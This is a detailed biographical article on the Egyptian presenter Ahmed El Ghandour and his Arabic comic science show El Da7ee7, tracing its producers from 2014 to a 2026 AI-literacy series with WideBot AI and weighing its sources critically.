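# Ahmed El Ghandour and the Arabic science show El Da7ee7

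## A biology student starts making videos, 2014 to 2017

Ahmed El Ghandour, born in 1994, is an Egyptian science communicator. Since 2014 he has hosted El Da7ee7 (الدحيح), a comic online show in Egyptian Arabic, a dialect widely understood in other Arab countries. The show began as a student's one-man YouTube channel about science and became one of the most watched knowledge shows in Arabic, with a team of writers and subjects as far from biology as Brexit. From 2017 larger organisations carried or produced his work: first AJ+ Arabic, the online video channel of the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera; then Shahid, the streaming service of the Saudi-owned broadcaster MBC; and then the New Media Academy, a digital media training body in Dubai. In 2026 he made a series about artificial intelligence with WideBot AI, an Egyptian company that builds Arabic-language AI systems.

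*Da7ee7* is Egyptian slang for a student who studies all the time, and *El* means "the". The 7 stands for the Arabic letter ح, a breathy h from deep in the throat. The Latin alphabet has no equivalent, so Arabic speakers typing in Latin letters use 7, which looks a little like ح. Spellings without the digit include El-Daheeh, Al-Daheeh and Addaheeh, the last because formal Arabic pronounces the l of the article as a d before another d. A science journalist who came to the show from the Arabic edition of *Nature* told the Knight Science Journalism Program (2025) that the title translates roughly as "the nerd". That is the usual English translation, but the British "swot" is probably closer because the Egyptian word is about studying. Viewers use the name for El Ghandour himself as much as for the programme.

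### Mansoura, Medina, Cairo

Much of the public story of El Ghandour's early life comes from one person, Taher El Moataz Bellah, who wrote the book *El Da7ee7: Behind the Scenes*. Elgarhy (2023) retells that story in *Behind the Nerd*, a profile for alumni of the American University in Cairo, and explains how the book came about. El Moataz Bellah, who graduated from the same university in 2014, was one of the show's first fans. He shared every episode, swapped articles and comments with El Ghandour, and later joined the show as a writer. In 2018 he began a book about several contemporary start-ups, with one chapter on El Da7ee7, and in 2019 he decided to devote the whole book to the show.

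El Moataz Bellah calls the result a case study, but he wrote it in the show's dialect and joking manner, for young viewers who had never read a book, and hoped they would hear El Ghandour's voice in it. As a friend and colleague writing in his subject's voice, he is not a detached biographer, and an alumni profile is also likely to be favorable. Still, he knew the channel almost from the start and is frank about how it looked then.

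El Ghandour was born in Mansoura, a city in the Nile Delta, and spent much of his childhood in Saudi Arabia. The World Governments Summit's speaker profile, *Ahmed AlGhandour*, describes him as "born and raised" in Mansoura, but Elgarhy's account of a Saudi childhood is more reliable because it is far more specific and relies on someone who worked with him. El Moataz Bellah traces El Ghandour's reading habit to boredom, as there was little to do except visit a bookshop and a sports club once a week. He finished his first complete novel at ten, and by middle school he was reading about the Second World War and the 2008 financial crisis.

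The eldest of five children, he also passed the hours on family drives from Medina to Jeddah by retelling what he had read. El Moataz Bellah emphasizes these journeys, saying that "he was a storyteller long before he knew it." The retelling does resemble his later work, which was to turn a lot of written material into talk. But biographers tend to pick out such details in hindsight, and many children who entertain their siblings never become presenters.

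His family paid for the best international schooling they could afford, then sent him to Egypt on his own, free to choose his subject. He studied biology at the American University in Cairo and graduated in 2016. *Ahmed Elghandour*, a short profile by the Saudi cultural centre Ithra, confirms that his degree was in biology. *A Critical Analysis of the Dialectic Science-Religion Relationship in Popular Science Show Discourse* (Abdelraouf, 2019), one of the few scholarly articles about the show, mistakenly introduces him as a young engineer.

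At university, El Ghandour started AUC Food, a WhatsApp group for sharing news of campus events that offered both an interesting talk and a free meal. In 2014 he became general manager of the student union and presented a YouTube programme about university and student affairs, separate from El Da7ee7.

### Three minutes on a scientific idea

El Ghandour has said that he started the channel after taking part in a science competition "at the British Consulate", in which each entrant had to present a scientific idea in three minutes. He said many people liked his explanation and asked him to make videos for YouTube.

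He did not name the competition, but it was very likely FameLab, which the British Council, the United Kingdom's cultural relations organisation, runs in Egypt. Its call for entrants, *Are you working or studying in science and engineering?*, invites Egyptians aged 18 to 40 to explain a scientific concept in three minutes. That format matches his description exactly, and "Consulate" in his account could easily be a slip for "Council" in speech or translation. If it was FameLab, he did not win the national final. The British Council's list of Egyptian winners from 2012 to 2021 does not include him, and the 2014 title went to Ahmed Badr, a medical student at Ain Shams University.

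FameLab rewards stagecraft as well as knowledge. Dina El-Zohiry, who won in Egypt in 2016 with a talk on bionics, had performed since childhood, and the British Council presents the contest as a way for her to combine her passions for science and the stage. Speakers have three minutes, enough for about one idea, to make strangers care about it. El Ghandour came away with a small audience that wanted more, which was a good reason to start a channel.

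### The first videos

El Ghandour released his first videos in August 2014, when he was twenty and had two years of his degree left. *Al Daheeh*, an entry in an online film and television database, gives the date as 31 August, but such databases are weak sources for dates. He worked alone, choosing and researching the topics, writing the scripts and presenting them to the camera in Egyptian Arabic with jokes.

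El Ghandour chose to speak Egyptian Arabic in his videos. Arabic news and textbooks use formal standard Arabic, which people learn at school and hardly anyone speaks at home. In Egyptian Arabic, a biology lesson sounds more like a clever friend talking, and jokes are easier to make.

Elgarhy describes the show's original formula as purely scientific findings and studies. It began to cover a wider range of fields only when El Ghandour took on other writers. She attributes its appeal partly to the timeliness of launching an online show and partly to its turn away from political satire.

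The channel still grew slowly at first. According to Abdelraouf, it had only a few hundred subscribers throughout its first year, then reached 100,000 by 2016. These numbers may be unreliable, since Abdelraouf's reference for the 100,000 is a page about TED, the American talks organisation. But a slow start followed by quick growth does fit what El Moataz Bellah remembers. He told Elgarhy that El Ghandour was "an average performer" in the first videos but kept at it and grew more comfortable with each one, and that anyone can see the change on YouTube.

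According to Abdelraouf, El Ghandour reworked the show after 2016, giving it a more professional look, opening each episode with a short comic scene, and turning the presenter into a character. El Ghandour has described this character as insecure, narcissistic and intellectually promiscuous. The character shows off his learning because he badly wants to impress, and the audience can laugh at him for it.

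Any explainer who spends a quarter of an hour telling listeners that he knows more than they do is tiresome. If he makes the showing-off itself the joke, he can include as much dry material as he likes, and viewers can enjoy feeling slightly superior to him while they learn it. The show's name had suggested this kind of joke from the beginning.

In an interview in early 2019, El Ghandour said that he wanted to "popularize" science for the general public, including people who have no interest in it or do not study it. He added jokes because comedy was, in his words, "the most appropriate approach for Egyptian society." By then the approach had plainly worked, so his explanation may be tidier than his thinking in 2014. It does explain why episodes open with a comic scene and turn to the science once people are already watching.

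### What an episode explained

The show's first big hit was a 2016 episode inspired by *Interstellar*, Christopher Nolan's 2014 film about astronauts who travel through a wormhole to look for a new home for humanity. Elgarhy calls the episode viral but doesn't describe its content. Using a film that millions of people had seen was a sensible way to reach viewers who wouldn't search for a physics lesson.

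Abdelraouf describes a slightly later episode, "Your atheist half" (*Nesfak al-molhed*), in much more detail. The episode is about free will and came out on 13 July 2017. The show was moving to AJ+ by then, and Abdelraouf counts the episode among those made with AJ+'s professional production. El Ghandour probably still wrote the script himself, since Elgarhy says other writers joined later.

The episode opens with the host asking, in formal Arabic, how creation began. He then turns to experiments that seem to separate what people do from what they consciously decide. He claims that each person has two independent halves, a "doer" and a "justifier". The doer acts, and the justifier then gives a reason, making one up if it cannot find one. A short on-screen caption in Egyptian Arabic summarizes the idea that the reason is created after the action.

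The title comes from a lecture by the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran at a 2006 conference on science and religion in California. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons have sometimes cut the band of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Experimenters can then question each half separately, and the two may give different answers. The left half, which controls speech in most people, will also readily explain an action that the right half started, although it has no access to the real cause. Ramachandran spoke of a man whose left half believed in God while his right half did not. El Ghandour passed on the lecture's closing question of which half is really the man and which should answer for what he believed.

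He told viewers that he had looked for a scientific paper behind Ramachandran's story and had not found one, so he could neither check the story properly nor read academic criticism of it. He then supported the general argument by citing other scientists.

Abdelraouf, a scholar of mass communication at Sultan Qaboos University in Oman and Al-Azhar University in Egypt, thinks the caveat was not enough. He objects that El Ghandour kept defending Ramachandran's argument for the rest of the episode and left out differing views. Part of his case relies on the Qur'an, which he reads as placing free will beyond dispute, and this will not persuade readers who do not share that premise. But his charge of one-sidedness is sound without the religious argument, at least if he describes the episode accurately. A man whose brain has been surgically divided may invent reasons for what he does, but that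 does not mean everyone does so all the time. People quite often state a reason first and act on it later. Abdelraouf writes that he detected no real intention on El Ghandour's part to promote atheism.

In remarks that a news site published in September 2017, two months after that episode, El Ghandour said that he made his videos to help and inspire students. He believed that little intellectual, social or technological progress was possible without the philosophy of science and history. Otherwise, he said, "in countries like ours, clouds of fundamentalism will loom."

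This is much more ambitious than making science fun. The philosophy and history of science are about how people come to know things and how often they have been wrong, and a viewer who learns some of this may start asking for evidence in other matters too. On this view, the most useful minute of "Your atheist half" was when he admitted he could not find the paper. Facts about black holes or genes do not protect anyone from fundamentalism, and he did not say they would. He made the remark in the year he enrolled for a master's degree in Hong Kong, and by then the show was on AJ+.

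## The show with AJ+ Arabic, 2017 to 2020

According to Elgarhy, El Ghandour signed with a production start-up called Post Office, which made a pilot episode of El Da7ee7 and then arranged for Al Jazeera's AJ+ Arabic to carry the series. AJ+ could already watch his old videos, but he had made those alone as a student, so the pilot gave the network a better idea of what the weekly show would be like.

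AJ+ very probably paid for the episodes, though Elgarhy mentions no fee and doesn't say who owned them. Abdelraouf writes that the show gained a professional team and production with the move, and SceneNow's *Science Whiz El Da7ee7 is Back With a New Show on Shahid* calls the series "AJ+ produced". AJ+ is part of Al Jazeera, which gets money from the Qatari state. However, Egypt Today's *Al Daheeh in shortlist for IBC's first Young Pioneer* (2019) credits El Ghandour as producer as well as host, and he seems to have kept some right to the El Da7ee7 name, since he took it to his next two employers.

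### Settling the date

Elgarhy dates the Post Office deal to 2018, which is almost certainly a year too late. An online episode database gives 31 July 2017 as the first broadcast. *The content presented in science and knowledge programs on YouTube* (Mourad, Ibrahim and Khalifa, 2025) summarises an earlier study by Yasmine Ibrahim, whose sample of El Ghandour's videos runs from that same day to April 2020. Abdelraouf also dates the show's move to AJ+ to 2017. When the show closed in June 2020, El Ghandour spoke of three consecutive years.

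Elgarhy says that El Ghandour signed the deal around the time he won a scholarship for his master's degree, and she dates both to 2018. But he enrolled at the University of Hong Kong in 2017. Moving both events back a year corrects the slip and makes her account agree with the others.

The show with AJ+ began in summer 2017, but the exact day is less certain. Abdelraouf groups "Your atheist half", which came out on 13 July, with the AJ+ episodes, although their regular run began at the end of the month. Either he misclassified a late solo video, or AJ+ was already involved by then.

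### A degree in Hong Kong and a team of writers

El Ghandour's master's was in education, and he had to travel between Hong Kong and Cairo for it while making episodes for AJ+. Abdelraouf counts more than 130 episodes under AJ+, and Egypt Today gave a total of 160 by September 2019. Even the lower figure is about one a week. Elgarhy writes that during this period El Ghandour realised he could not go on as both the only writer and the presenter.

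El Ghandour asked El Moataz Bellah, an early fan, to join a new team of writers. According to Raya Agency's short biography, *EL MOATAZ BELLAH Taher*, he was born in 1990, trained as an engineer and worked in oil and gas drilling before he took up writing.

Sources differ on how much of the show he wrote. Raya Agency calls him the show's author, and CairoScene's *The Talents Behind Hit YouTube Show El Da7ee7 Are Releasing a New Book* calls him "the screenwriter behind" it. Both make the show sound like one man's work, but both were introducing him to readers as an author. Elgarhy, who interviewed him, describes him as a contributing writer on a team, which is more believable for a show that released an episode a week.

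El Moataz Bellah thinks the show lasted because El Ghandour stopped making it alone. He told Elgarhy that El Ghandour "had to be mature enough to be willing to delegate." His praise deserves some skepticism, since El Ghandour's decision to delegate included hiring him. Still, it is hard to see how one person could have researched and scripted a new subject every week for three years, especially while finishing a degree on another continent.

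### "Will the Arab audience care?"

The new writers had different interests, and the show's subjects spread beyond scientific findings. SceneNow lists philosophy, maths and psychology alongside the sciences as subjects El Ghandour became known for, and Elgarhy mentions the history of the Berlin Wall. In a 2019 study summarised by Mourad and colleagues, Sherine Kadwany described El Da7ee7 and two other Egyptian science channels as simplifying both the natural and the social sciences.

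When someone proposed a large or distant subject, the team asked whether an Arab audience would care. Brexit, Britain's departure from the European Union after a 2016 referendum, was an especially hard test because it did not directly involve any Arab country or any biology, and much of the debate was about trade rules. El Moataz Bellah says the episode did really well. He concludes that Arab viewers "don't just want local news and comedy" and would like to know what is happening in the rest of the world.

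He may well be right, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Elgarhy writes that viewership rose because the show covered a wider range of subjects, but the show also gained a network and a professional crew in the same years, and either could have brought in viewers too. She gives no figure for the Brexit episode. The team needed to know whether the audience would follow El Ghandour to a subject well outside science, and the episode's success does at least show that it would.

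Brexit was also a safe political subject, because an Egyptian comedian could explain it at length without offending anyone in Cairo or Doha. Foreign affairs let the writers cover politics while avoiding political satire.

### How the team built an episode

Elgarhy's interview and Abdelraouf's close reading of eight episodes together give a fair idea of how the team worked.

Yasmine Ibrahim found that El Da7ee7 and Egychology, another Egyptian channel, mostly covered topics that had already prompted discussion on social media.

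The next step was reading, which for the episodes Abdelraouf studied included a lot of popular science. Several of them draw on Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, which explains evolution from the point of view of genes. For "Controlling the mind", in April 2018, the team put the cover of Sam Harris's *Free Will* on the video's thumbnail. Harris argues that free will is an illusion. Books like these make a strong case for one view, and a writer who condenses one into a quarter of an hour will tend to leave out the objections. This probably explains some of the one-sidedness that Abdelraouf complains of.

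The script turned the reading into a performance. "What a coincidence!", from July 2019, is about why the laws of physics seem so well suited to life. One answer is that there are many universes and we naturally find ourselves in one where life is possible, much as somebody has to win a lottery. So the episode opens with a comic lottery scene in which El Ghandour draws scratch cards. Later he lowers his voice four times, as if sharing a secret, to tell viewers that they are the ones missing something. The episode lasts 16 minutes, and Scoop Empire gives the usual length as 5 to 15.

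El Ghandour spoke Egyptian Arabic but kept scientific terms in English. Abdelraouf objects that ordinary viewers could not follow these terms and that they drew attention to the presenter rather than the subject. Drawing attention to himself is partly the joke, because the character he plays is desperate to look clever, but viewers who knew no English would still not have understood the terms.

The AJ+ production added on-screen pictures and captions to El Ghandour's talk. In "Dinosaur shawarma", from March 2018, he spends more than a minute on a photograph of *Archaeopteryx*, a fossil animal with features of both dinosaurs and birds.

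Finally, the team listed its sources under the video. "Dinosaur shawarma" had thirteen links. Abdelraouf dismisses them as equally biased, while Yasmine Ibrahim says the lists help viewers read further on difficult questions. The lists let sceptics check the work, which is unusual for a comedy show, though few viewers will open thirteen links.

### The quarrel over religion

Most of the criticism from named critics in these years was about God. Abdelraouf reports that some viewers accused the show of promoting atheism, while others defended it as an attempt to raise questions. The video bloggers Fadhel Suleiman, Eyad Qenibi and Hazem Showman posted responses, and Ahmed Zayed posted one in support. Most of the hostile responses were titled as refutations. "What a coincidence!" alone had received 18,000 comments by the time Abdelraouf wrote.

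His own objections to the evolution episodes are weak. He treats evolution as an unsettled question and faults El Ghandour for speaking of a scientific "consensus" that birds descend from dinosaurs, although that consensus exists. He invokes "many experimental studies" against common ancestry with the African apes, but his reference is a book about Nietzsche's anti-Darwinism. He also disputes the idea that humans once had tails by citing medical journal papers about tail-like growths, but these are not evidence against evolution.

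Abdelraouf is more interesting on what El Ghandour avoided. In "Dinosaur shawarma", El Ghandour says that in 1859 a scientist, whose name we don't really know, published a book whose name we don't know either. He means Darwin and *On the Origin of Species*. Abdelraouf takes this as deliberate concealment. It works better as a joke about concealment, since viewers who half remember the date can work out the answer and enjoy watching the host avoid saying it. But Abdelraouf is surely right that El Ghandour knew how touchy the subject was.

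Abdelraouf also counts 17 uses of "may be" or "perhaps" and 12 of "expect" or "predict" in "What a coincidence!", and he argues that they cast doubt on religious accounts of creation. But nobody has observed another universe, so a presenter explaining the idea should use such words often. Abdelraouf also objects to "consensus" in another episode, which leaves the host little room to express either confidence or doubt. His better complaint is that the episode on other universes never mentions the possibility of a creator, which would have occurred to most of the audience.

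### An Egyptian on a Qatari channel

In June 2017, weeks before the first AJ+ episodes, Egypt joined Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in cutting ties with Qatar. Egypt accused Al Jazeera of promoting terrorism. Although his show was about science, El Ghandour was working for a broadcaster that his own government treated as an enemy.

The journalist Ahmed Sultan (2021) writes in *El Da7ee7 Returns*, an Arabic article for the site NoonPost, that this made some circles in the Egyptian government suspicious. They thought the Qatari platform was using El Ghandour as a "lever" to reach viewers who would never have looked for Al Jazeera's political coverage. These viewers would come for the science and then find the politics next to it. This is a sensible explanation of why a news network might want a comic science show, and it would not require El Ghandour to mention politics.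 It is also nearly impossible to disprove, because any popular show on a network brings viewers to the rest of it.

Sultan does not name the people who thought this, and El Ghandour does not seem to have answered them in public. In 2021, however, he defended his contract with an Emirati producer within hours of Sultan's article.

Not everyone in the Egyptian media held the Qatari connection against him. In September 2019 Egypt Today called him "an icon of the new media and education in the Arab world" and gave his subscriber numbers on AJ+ without comment. The outlet was nonetheless hostile to Al Jazeera. Five months later it ran *Qatari regime cuts Al-Jazeera funds, causes big layoff* (2020), a report of an Egyptian television host's attack on the network.

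### June 2020

On 9 June 2020 El Ghandour announced on social media that the show was over. AJ+ said its production plans "during the current difficult period" did not allow the show to continue. Sultan describes the official reason as an internal reorganisation under pandemic conditions, and says El Ghandour thanked the network and the team without explaining why the show had ended. The show did not end because of his reputation; Harvard University's Arab Conference had invited him to speak that March.

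The simplest explanation is that AJ+ was short of money or could not film properly. The website El-Shai gives "budgeting issues" as the reason, though this may only be a loose paraphrase of the network's statement. Mohamed Al-Baaz, the television host in Egypt Today's February report, had claimed that Al Jazeera's funding was falling severely, but this is weak evidence because he regularly criticized Qatar and relied on unknown sources.

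Sultan finds the official reason hard to believe. He asks why AJ+, if it was reorganising, would drop its most important programme and keep lesser ones. Cost may have been the reason, since a weekly show with several writers and a crew may have been among AJ+'s more expensive programmes, but this is a guess.

Others linked his departure to the Egyptian government. Sultan reports a common belief that El Ghandour wanted to avoid a clash with the government, but later in the same article he writes that El Ghandour was said to have left under its pressure. The two versions differ on whether he left as a precaution or because he was pressured, and neither fits easily with AJ+'s statement that the decision was its own. Sultan was writing a year afterwards, in an article attacking El Ghandour's next move, and he gives no source for either version.

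Egyptians who dealt with Al Jazeera faced real danger. *Egyptian journalist arrested after appearing on Al Jazeera*, a mid-2020 statement by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, calls for the release of the journalist Mohamed Monir and counts five journalists detained in Egypt since the pandemic began. It does not mention El Ghandour. By then he had worked openly for AJ+ through three years of the boycott, so anyone who blames Egyptian pressure has to explain why it came, or began to work, only in 2020. Pressure is possible, but the production problems are the only reason anyone directly involved has given, and they are plausible for the first summer of the pandemic.

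Rumours about what he would do next started at once. According to El-Shai, some people expected him to go back to his own channels, while others thought he would sign with the Egyptian broadcaster DMC or with MBC. He signed with MBC, but the new programme would be on its paid streaming service, and many of his viewers were furious at having to pay.

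## The return under new producers, 2020 to 2026

Shahid's paywalled programme was *Mathaf El Da7ee7* ("El Da7ee7's Museum"), which began in October 2020. It is set in a wax museum of historical figures, and one of the statues is El Da7ee7. According to the synopsis in Critic, Sir!'s *Al Daheeh Museum*, an entry in an online film and television database, the statues come to life after sunset and history repeats itself.

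On YouTube, El Ghandour had mostly talked to the camera after a short comic scene. In the museum, the comic scene seems to have become the whole programme. SceneNow wrote before the release that the wax figures would act out old stories and that he would concentrate on history. The YouTube show had covered a wider range of subjects, including physics, psychology and the Berlin Wall. The new format needs actors, costumes and a set, which a subscription service can pay for. The wax El Da7ee7 was also a good joke, because the character is vain and would expect a place among the great figures of history.

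It is unclear how many episodes Shahid commissioned or why the arrangement ended. Eight months after the museum opened, El Ghandour was making El Da7ee7 again, free on YouTube. The anger over the paywall may have influenced his decision, but he could also have had a better offer.

### An academy founded by Dubai's ruler

The new producer was the New Media Academy. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the ruler of Dubai and prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, launched it on 15 June 2020, six days after El Ghandour announced the end of the show at AJ+. Dubai Media Office's launch announcement, *Mohammed bin Rashid launches New Media Academy in Dubai*, doesn't mention making shows and describes a school that would train social media influencers and the people who run communications for governments and companies, at first through online courses.

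*New Media Academy Hails Successful First Year* (FH, 2021), a report from the Emirati state news agency WAM, counts 7,000 "creative items" from the academy's first year, including work for a campaign that promoted the Emirates as a winter destination. It says the academy produced the new season of El Da7ee7 and lists the show among the year's successes. Rashid Al Awadi, the academy's chief executive, said he wanted to prepare professionals who could present "an optimal civilised image of our region," an aim that a popular Arabic show about knowledge serves very well without having to praise Dubai.

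Dubai's government therefore very probably paid for the show, though the size of the budget is unknown. El Ghandour had moved from a network that received Qatari state money to an academy in the UAE, which had joined Egypt in boycotting Qatar until January 2021. This was a safer arrangement for an Egyptian presenter.

### One season on a museum's channel

The first New Media season ran on the academy's YouTube channel from June to December 2021. The next ran from May to November 2022 on the channel of the Museum of the Future, a technology museum that had opened in Dubai that February and could benefit from the show's existing audience. Transcript.LOL's *Museum of The Future متحف المستقبل Transcript on Youtube* lists one of the episodes on that channel, a history of the internet.

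The move seems to have lasted only for that season, since TheTVDB, an episode database, uses the museum's name only for the 2022 season. By March 2024 an episode about the *One Thousand and One Nights* was on a channel called NewMedia_Life, according to the University of St Andrews, which lists it among the media work of its scholar Orhan Elmaz. The university mistakenly assigns the episode to *Mathaf El Da7ee7*, but the listing suggests that the writers drew on specialists as well as popular books.

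In January 2023 the academy sold the next three seasons to Starzplay, a streaming service that then had 2.1 million subscribers in 19 countries. Arab News' *Starzplay signs partnership deal with the New Media Academy to stream ‘Al-Daheeh’* (2023) reports that subscribers would get each episode two weeks before it reached any other platform. This let the academy earn money from the show without locking out people who would not pay, and a two-week wait was much easier to accept than Shahid's paywall.

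### Longer episodes on almost anything

Episodes had grown much longer by then. The thirty videos El Ghandour released on YouTube between August 2014 and December 2016 last from 4 to 13 minutes, according to Critic, Sir!, which mistakenly includes them in its entry on the museum programme. AJ+ episodes usually ran for 5 to 15 minutes. The *One Thousand and One Nights* episode lasts 24 minutes, and the one on the history of the internet lasts 30.

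The same list corrects two points in Elgarhy's account of the early channel. It dates the *Interstellar* episode to December 2014, soon after the film came out, which is more plausible than her date of 2016. It also shows that the channel was never purely scientific. El Ghandour's second video was about branding and his sixth about inflation, and in 2016 he explained transfer pricing, the prices that branches of one company charge each other, which can shift profits to lower-tax countries. The writers who joined later widened the range of topics much further.

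The release schedule also changed. By TheTVDB's count, AJ+ released 104 episodes in 2019, about two a week all year round. New Media released episodes at nearly the same pace, but in seasons of just over fifty with breaks between them. The longest early break ran from December 2021 to May 2022. The team probably needed the breaks because it had to research and stage half an hour of material for each episode.

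The entry *Al Daheeh* describes most episodes of the last New Media season, and roughly a third of them were about science, medicine or engineering. Their subjects included ants, kidney dialysis, blood donation and the history of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. The other episodes ranged from Pablo Escobar and blue jeans to Tolstoy's flight from his estate and the basketball player Stephen Curry. The political episodes were still mostly about foreign subjects, such as Taiwan and Catalonia.

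Arabic history and literature had become a large part of the show. The pre-Islamic poet and prince Imru' al-Qais got two episodes. Others covered the outlaw poets of Arabia, a famine in Fatimid Egypt, and Abd al-Rahman, who escaped the massacre of his family in Syria and founded a new state in Spain. Such stories suit longer episodes because a life has a plot, which a finding in genetics often lacks. The museum programme, where El Ghandour had spent his time on history, may also have influenced these episodes.

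He still aimed to show viewers how people come to know things, though this subject was harder to interest them in than Batman. One episode of the last season explains how the scientific method produces its "miracles" by following the laws of nature, and another uses mathematics to show why people see patterns that are not there. He had already made videos on peer review and on the difference between correlation and cause in late 2016, when he was still working alone.

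### The last Da7ee7 on Earth

In March 2025, while the New Media partnership was still running, El Ghandour joined a cartoon series. Egyptian Streets' *Ahmed El-Ghandour Joins Spacetoon for a New Cartoon Series* (2025) reports that Spacetoon, an Arabic children's channel, announced *Akher Daheeh Ala El Ard* ("The Last Da7ee7 on Earth") on 16 March, its 25th anniversary. El Ghandour was to voice the main character, and the trade magazine BroadcastPro ME said the series would premiere "soon".

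A later article, SceneNow's *Ahmed El Ghandour Unveils ‘The Last Da7ee7 on Earth’ on Spacetoon*, says the series has eight episodes and mentions a teaser poster, but still gives no release date. There is no sign that Spacetoon had shown the series by early December 2026, more than twenty months after announcing it. Animation takes a long time to make, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean that the channel has cancelled the series.

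### "With new sources"

The partnership with New Media ended in early February 2026. The last episode appears to have come out on 3 February. By 12 February, Bouzaroita (2026) had reported in *WideBot AI, Ahmed El-Ghandour Partner to Drive AI Literacy in Arab World* that El Ghandour had recently announced the end of the partnership. The farewell post probably appeared between those dates.

The show published the post on Facebook, and the Saudi newspaper Okaz quotes it at length. In it, the team writes that after nearly five years, El Da7ee7 "reaches the end of its journey with New Media." They thank viewers for 4.7 billion views and recall the places where people watched: schools, universities, trains, airports and microbuses, the shared vans that millions of Egyptians take to work. They call the show "a companion on journeys and a friend in foreign lands" and say many people fell asleep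 to it at night. They also thank the crew and New Media, and close with "Until we meet again soon with new sources."

That last phrase is both a joke about the reading lists under the videos and a promise to return, but many fans missed the promise. Lovin's *El Daheeh Announces the End of an Era* describes widespread mourning online from people who thought the show was over, and explains that only the partnership had ended and the show was taking a short break.

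Neither the post as Okaz quotes it nor Lovin's article gives a reason. The post's tone is warm towards the academy, so there may have been no quarrel, but a public farewell might not mention one. The contract may simply have run out.

As of early December 2026, ten months into the break, El Da7ee7 does not seem to have come back with any producer. El Ghandour has returned to the screen, but in a different series about a single subject.

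### Calculators, looms and ChatGPT

He had already explained artificial intelligence in a 2023 episode of El Da7ee7 called "Chat GPT". It probably came out in the spring, since it covers the announcement of GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. Two summaries, Video Highlight's *Chat GPT* and Coconote's *The Evolution and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), give much the same outline of the episode. Software wrote both, so they follow the order of the argument fairly well but are unreliable on its jokes and exact wording.

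The episode opens with a comic scene in which an AI system replaces a man called Mr Basyouni. Someone defends natural intelligence, apparently on the same grounds as breastfeeding and natural honey. El Ghandour then turns to older fears of technology, describing how mathematics teachers protested against calculators in April 1986 and how workers in nineteenth-century Britain broke into factories and smashed the machines. People no longer fear calculators, and machines now make most of the things people use.

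He then turns to the present, where one camp thinks AI threatens many jobs and the other thinks the fear is unreasonable. Until late 2022, both agreed that the technology was far from clever enough to replace people in certain roles. Both had to reconsider when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gained a million users in five days.

He also explains how ChatGPT works. A language model learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next word. It does this with a neural network, a program loosely modelled on the brain, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, while BERT, an earlier Google model, had 110 million. People then trained ChatGPT further to be polite and avoid offensive answers. According to Coconote, he says in the episode that the model could write essays, raps and computer code but struggled with logic and mathematics,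 though this account of its weaknesses is now badly out of date.

He advised people to learn to use the new tools for work, as an earlier generation learned to use computers. He cited prompt engineering, the job of writing good instructions for AI systems, as an example of new work.

The comparison with calculators and looms is reassuring, but it proves less than it seems to. The teachers of 1986 worried mainly about whether children would learn arithmetic, which is a different question from who will have a job. The machine-breakers worried about their livelihoods, and many were right to. A weaver who lost his trade was not helped by the fact that everyone now wears factory-made cloth. Learning to use AI is sensible advice for an individual viewer, but it doesn't show how many jobs will be left for the audience as a whole. El Ghandour seems to have recognized some of this, because he went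 beyond the old examples and had both camps change their minds after ChatGPT.

Later episodes covered AI companies and the fear of AI. The last New Media season has an episode on Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI systems run on, and another on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The description of the Altman episode ends with the question of whether AI is a tool for humanity or "a danger that has gotten out of control". An episode on *Frankenstein* suggests that this worry comes partly from Mary Shelley's novel, which it credits with a lasting suspicion of scientific progress. As with the calculators, a fear is easier to laugh at when it has a long history, but an old fear can still be justified.

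### A series named after a product

El Ghandour announced his next project within days of leaving New Media. He and WideBot AI presented "AQL with El-Ghandour", a series to explain AI in Arabic, at an AI summit in Cairo hosted by Egypt's communications ministry and officially sponsored by WideBot. Bouzaroita reports that he praised the company from the stage for having "started from scratch in Egypt" and jokingly called himself the second stakeholder.

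The first episode came out on 26 August 2026, free on WideBot's YouTube channel. *WideBot And Ahmed El Ghandour Launch “AQL with El-Ghandour”* (Mohamed, 2026) describes a plan for sixteen episodes in four waves. It is unclear how many have followed. El Ghandour said he wanted the course to be a simple introduction to AI for "the average person, not the engineer". It would leave out equations and cover ideas and the effects of AI on medicine, government, business and society.

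The titles sound like his. "Very Neural Networks" is a pun, because the Arabic word for "neural" also means "nervous" or "bad-tempered". Others are "Naughty Language Models", "Chatbots and Motorcycles" and "Science Doesn't Measure by Eggplant". The subjects start with the basics, followed by data and language models, then what AI can do and how people use it.

The announcements contain more questions than answers about jobs and risks. Mohamed lists which tasks could become automated and how people's relationship with technology is changing. SceneNow's *Egypt's WideBot & Media Persona Al-Daheeh Launch Arabic AI Ed Series* (2026) says the series will cover ethics, changes to jobs, and both opportunities and risks. Bouzaroita also asks how much people will still decide for themselves. WideBot says that it wants the public to understand the technology's limits and that the series will avoid hype.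 These aims are sensible, but stating them does not ensure that the sixteen episodes will be more than advertising.

WideBot has a clear interest in the result because it sells AI systems to organisations. It calls its range of Arabic AI products Aql, an Arabic word for mind or reason, so the title of the series includes the product name. Bouzaroita writes that the company considers informed adoption especially important among decision-makers in government and business, who are also the people most likely to buy from it.

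His earlier backers in Qatar and Dubai may have wanted goodwill or viewers, but they had little to gain from what he said about ants or black holes. WideBot gains if his audience comes to think that AI is useful and that Arabic speakers need their own. This doesn't make the episodes wrong, and the company, which knows the technology, may well have caught mistakes that a team of comedy writers would miss. But viewers have reason to listen more carefully when the subject is what Arabic AI does badly, or whether an organisation needs it at all.

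WideBot's case for the series starts from a real shortage of Arabic training data. According to Bouzaroita, Arabic makes up only 0.66 per cent of the web data used to train the world's AI models, so the models handle the language less well. SceneNow reports that WideBot hopes more accessible Arabic material will improve the systems over time as well as public understanding. Sixteen videos are far too few to affect training data, but they could help people who have never heard anyone explain a language model in their own dialect, which is the better reason for making them.

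On 2 September, a week after the first episode, El Ghandour was due to appear in a 25-minute conference session called "The Rise of Arabic AI: How MENA Is Building Its Own AI Future" (MENA is the Middle East and North Africa). The session's subject was very close to WideBot's sales pitch. The organisers' speaker page, One Giant Leap's *Ahmed El Ghandour*, describes him as a "Creator/Influencer" whose series makes AI relevant to "individuals, businesses, and decision-makers".

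## His place among Arabic-language science communicators

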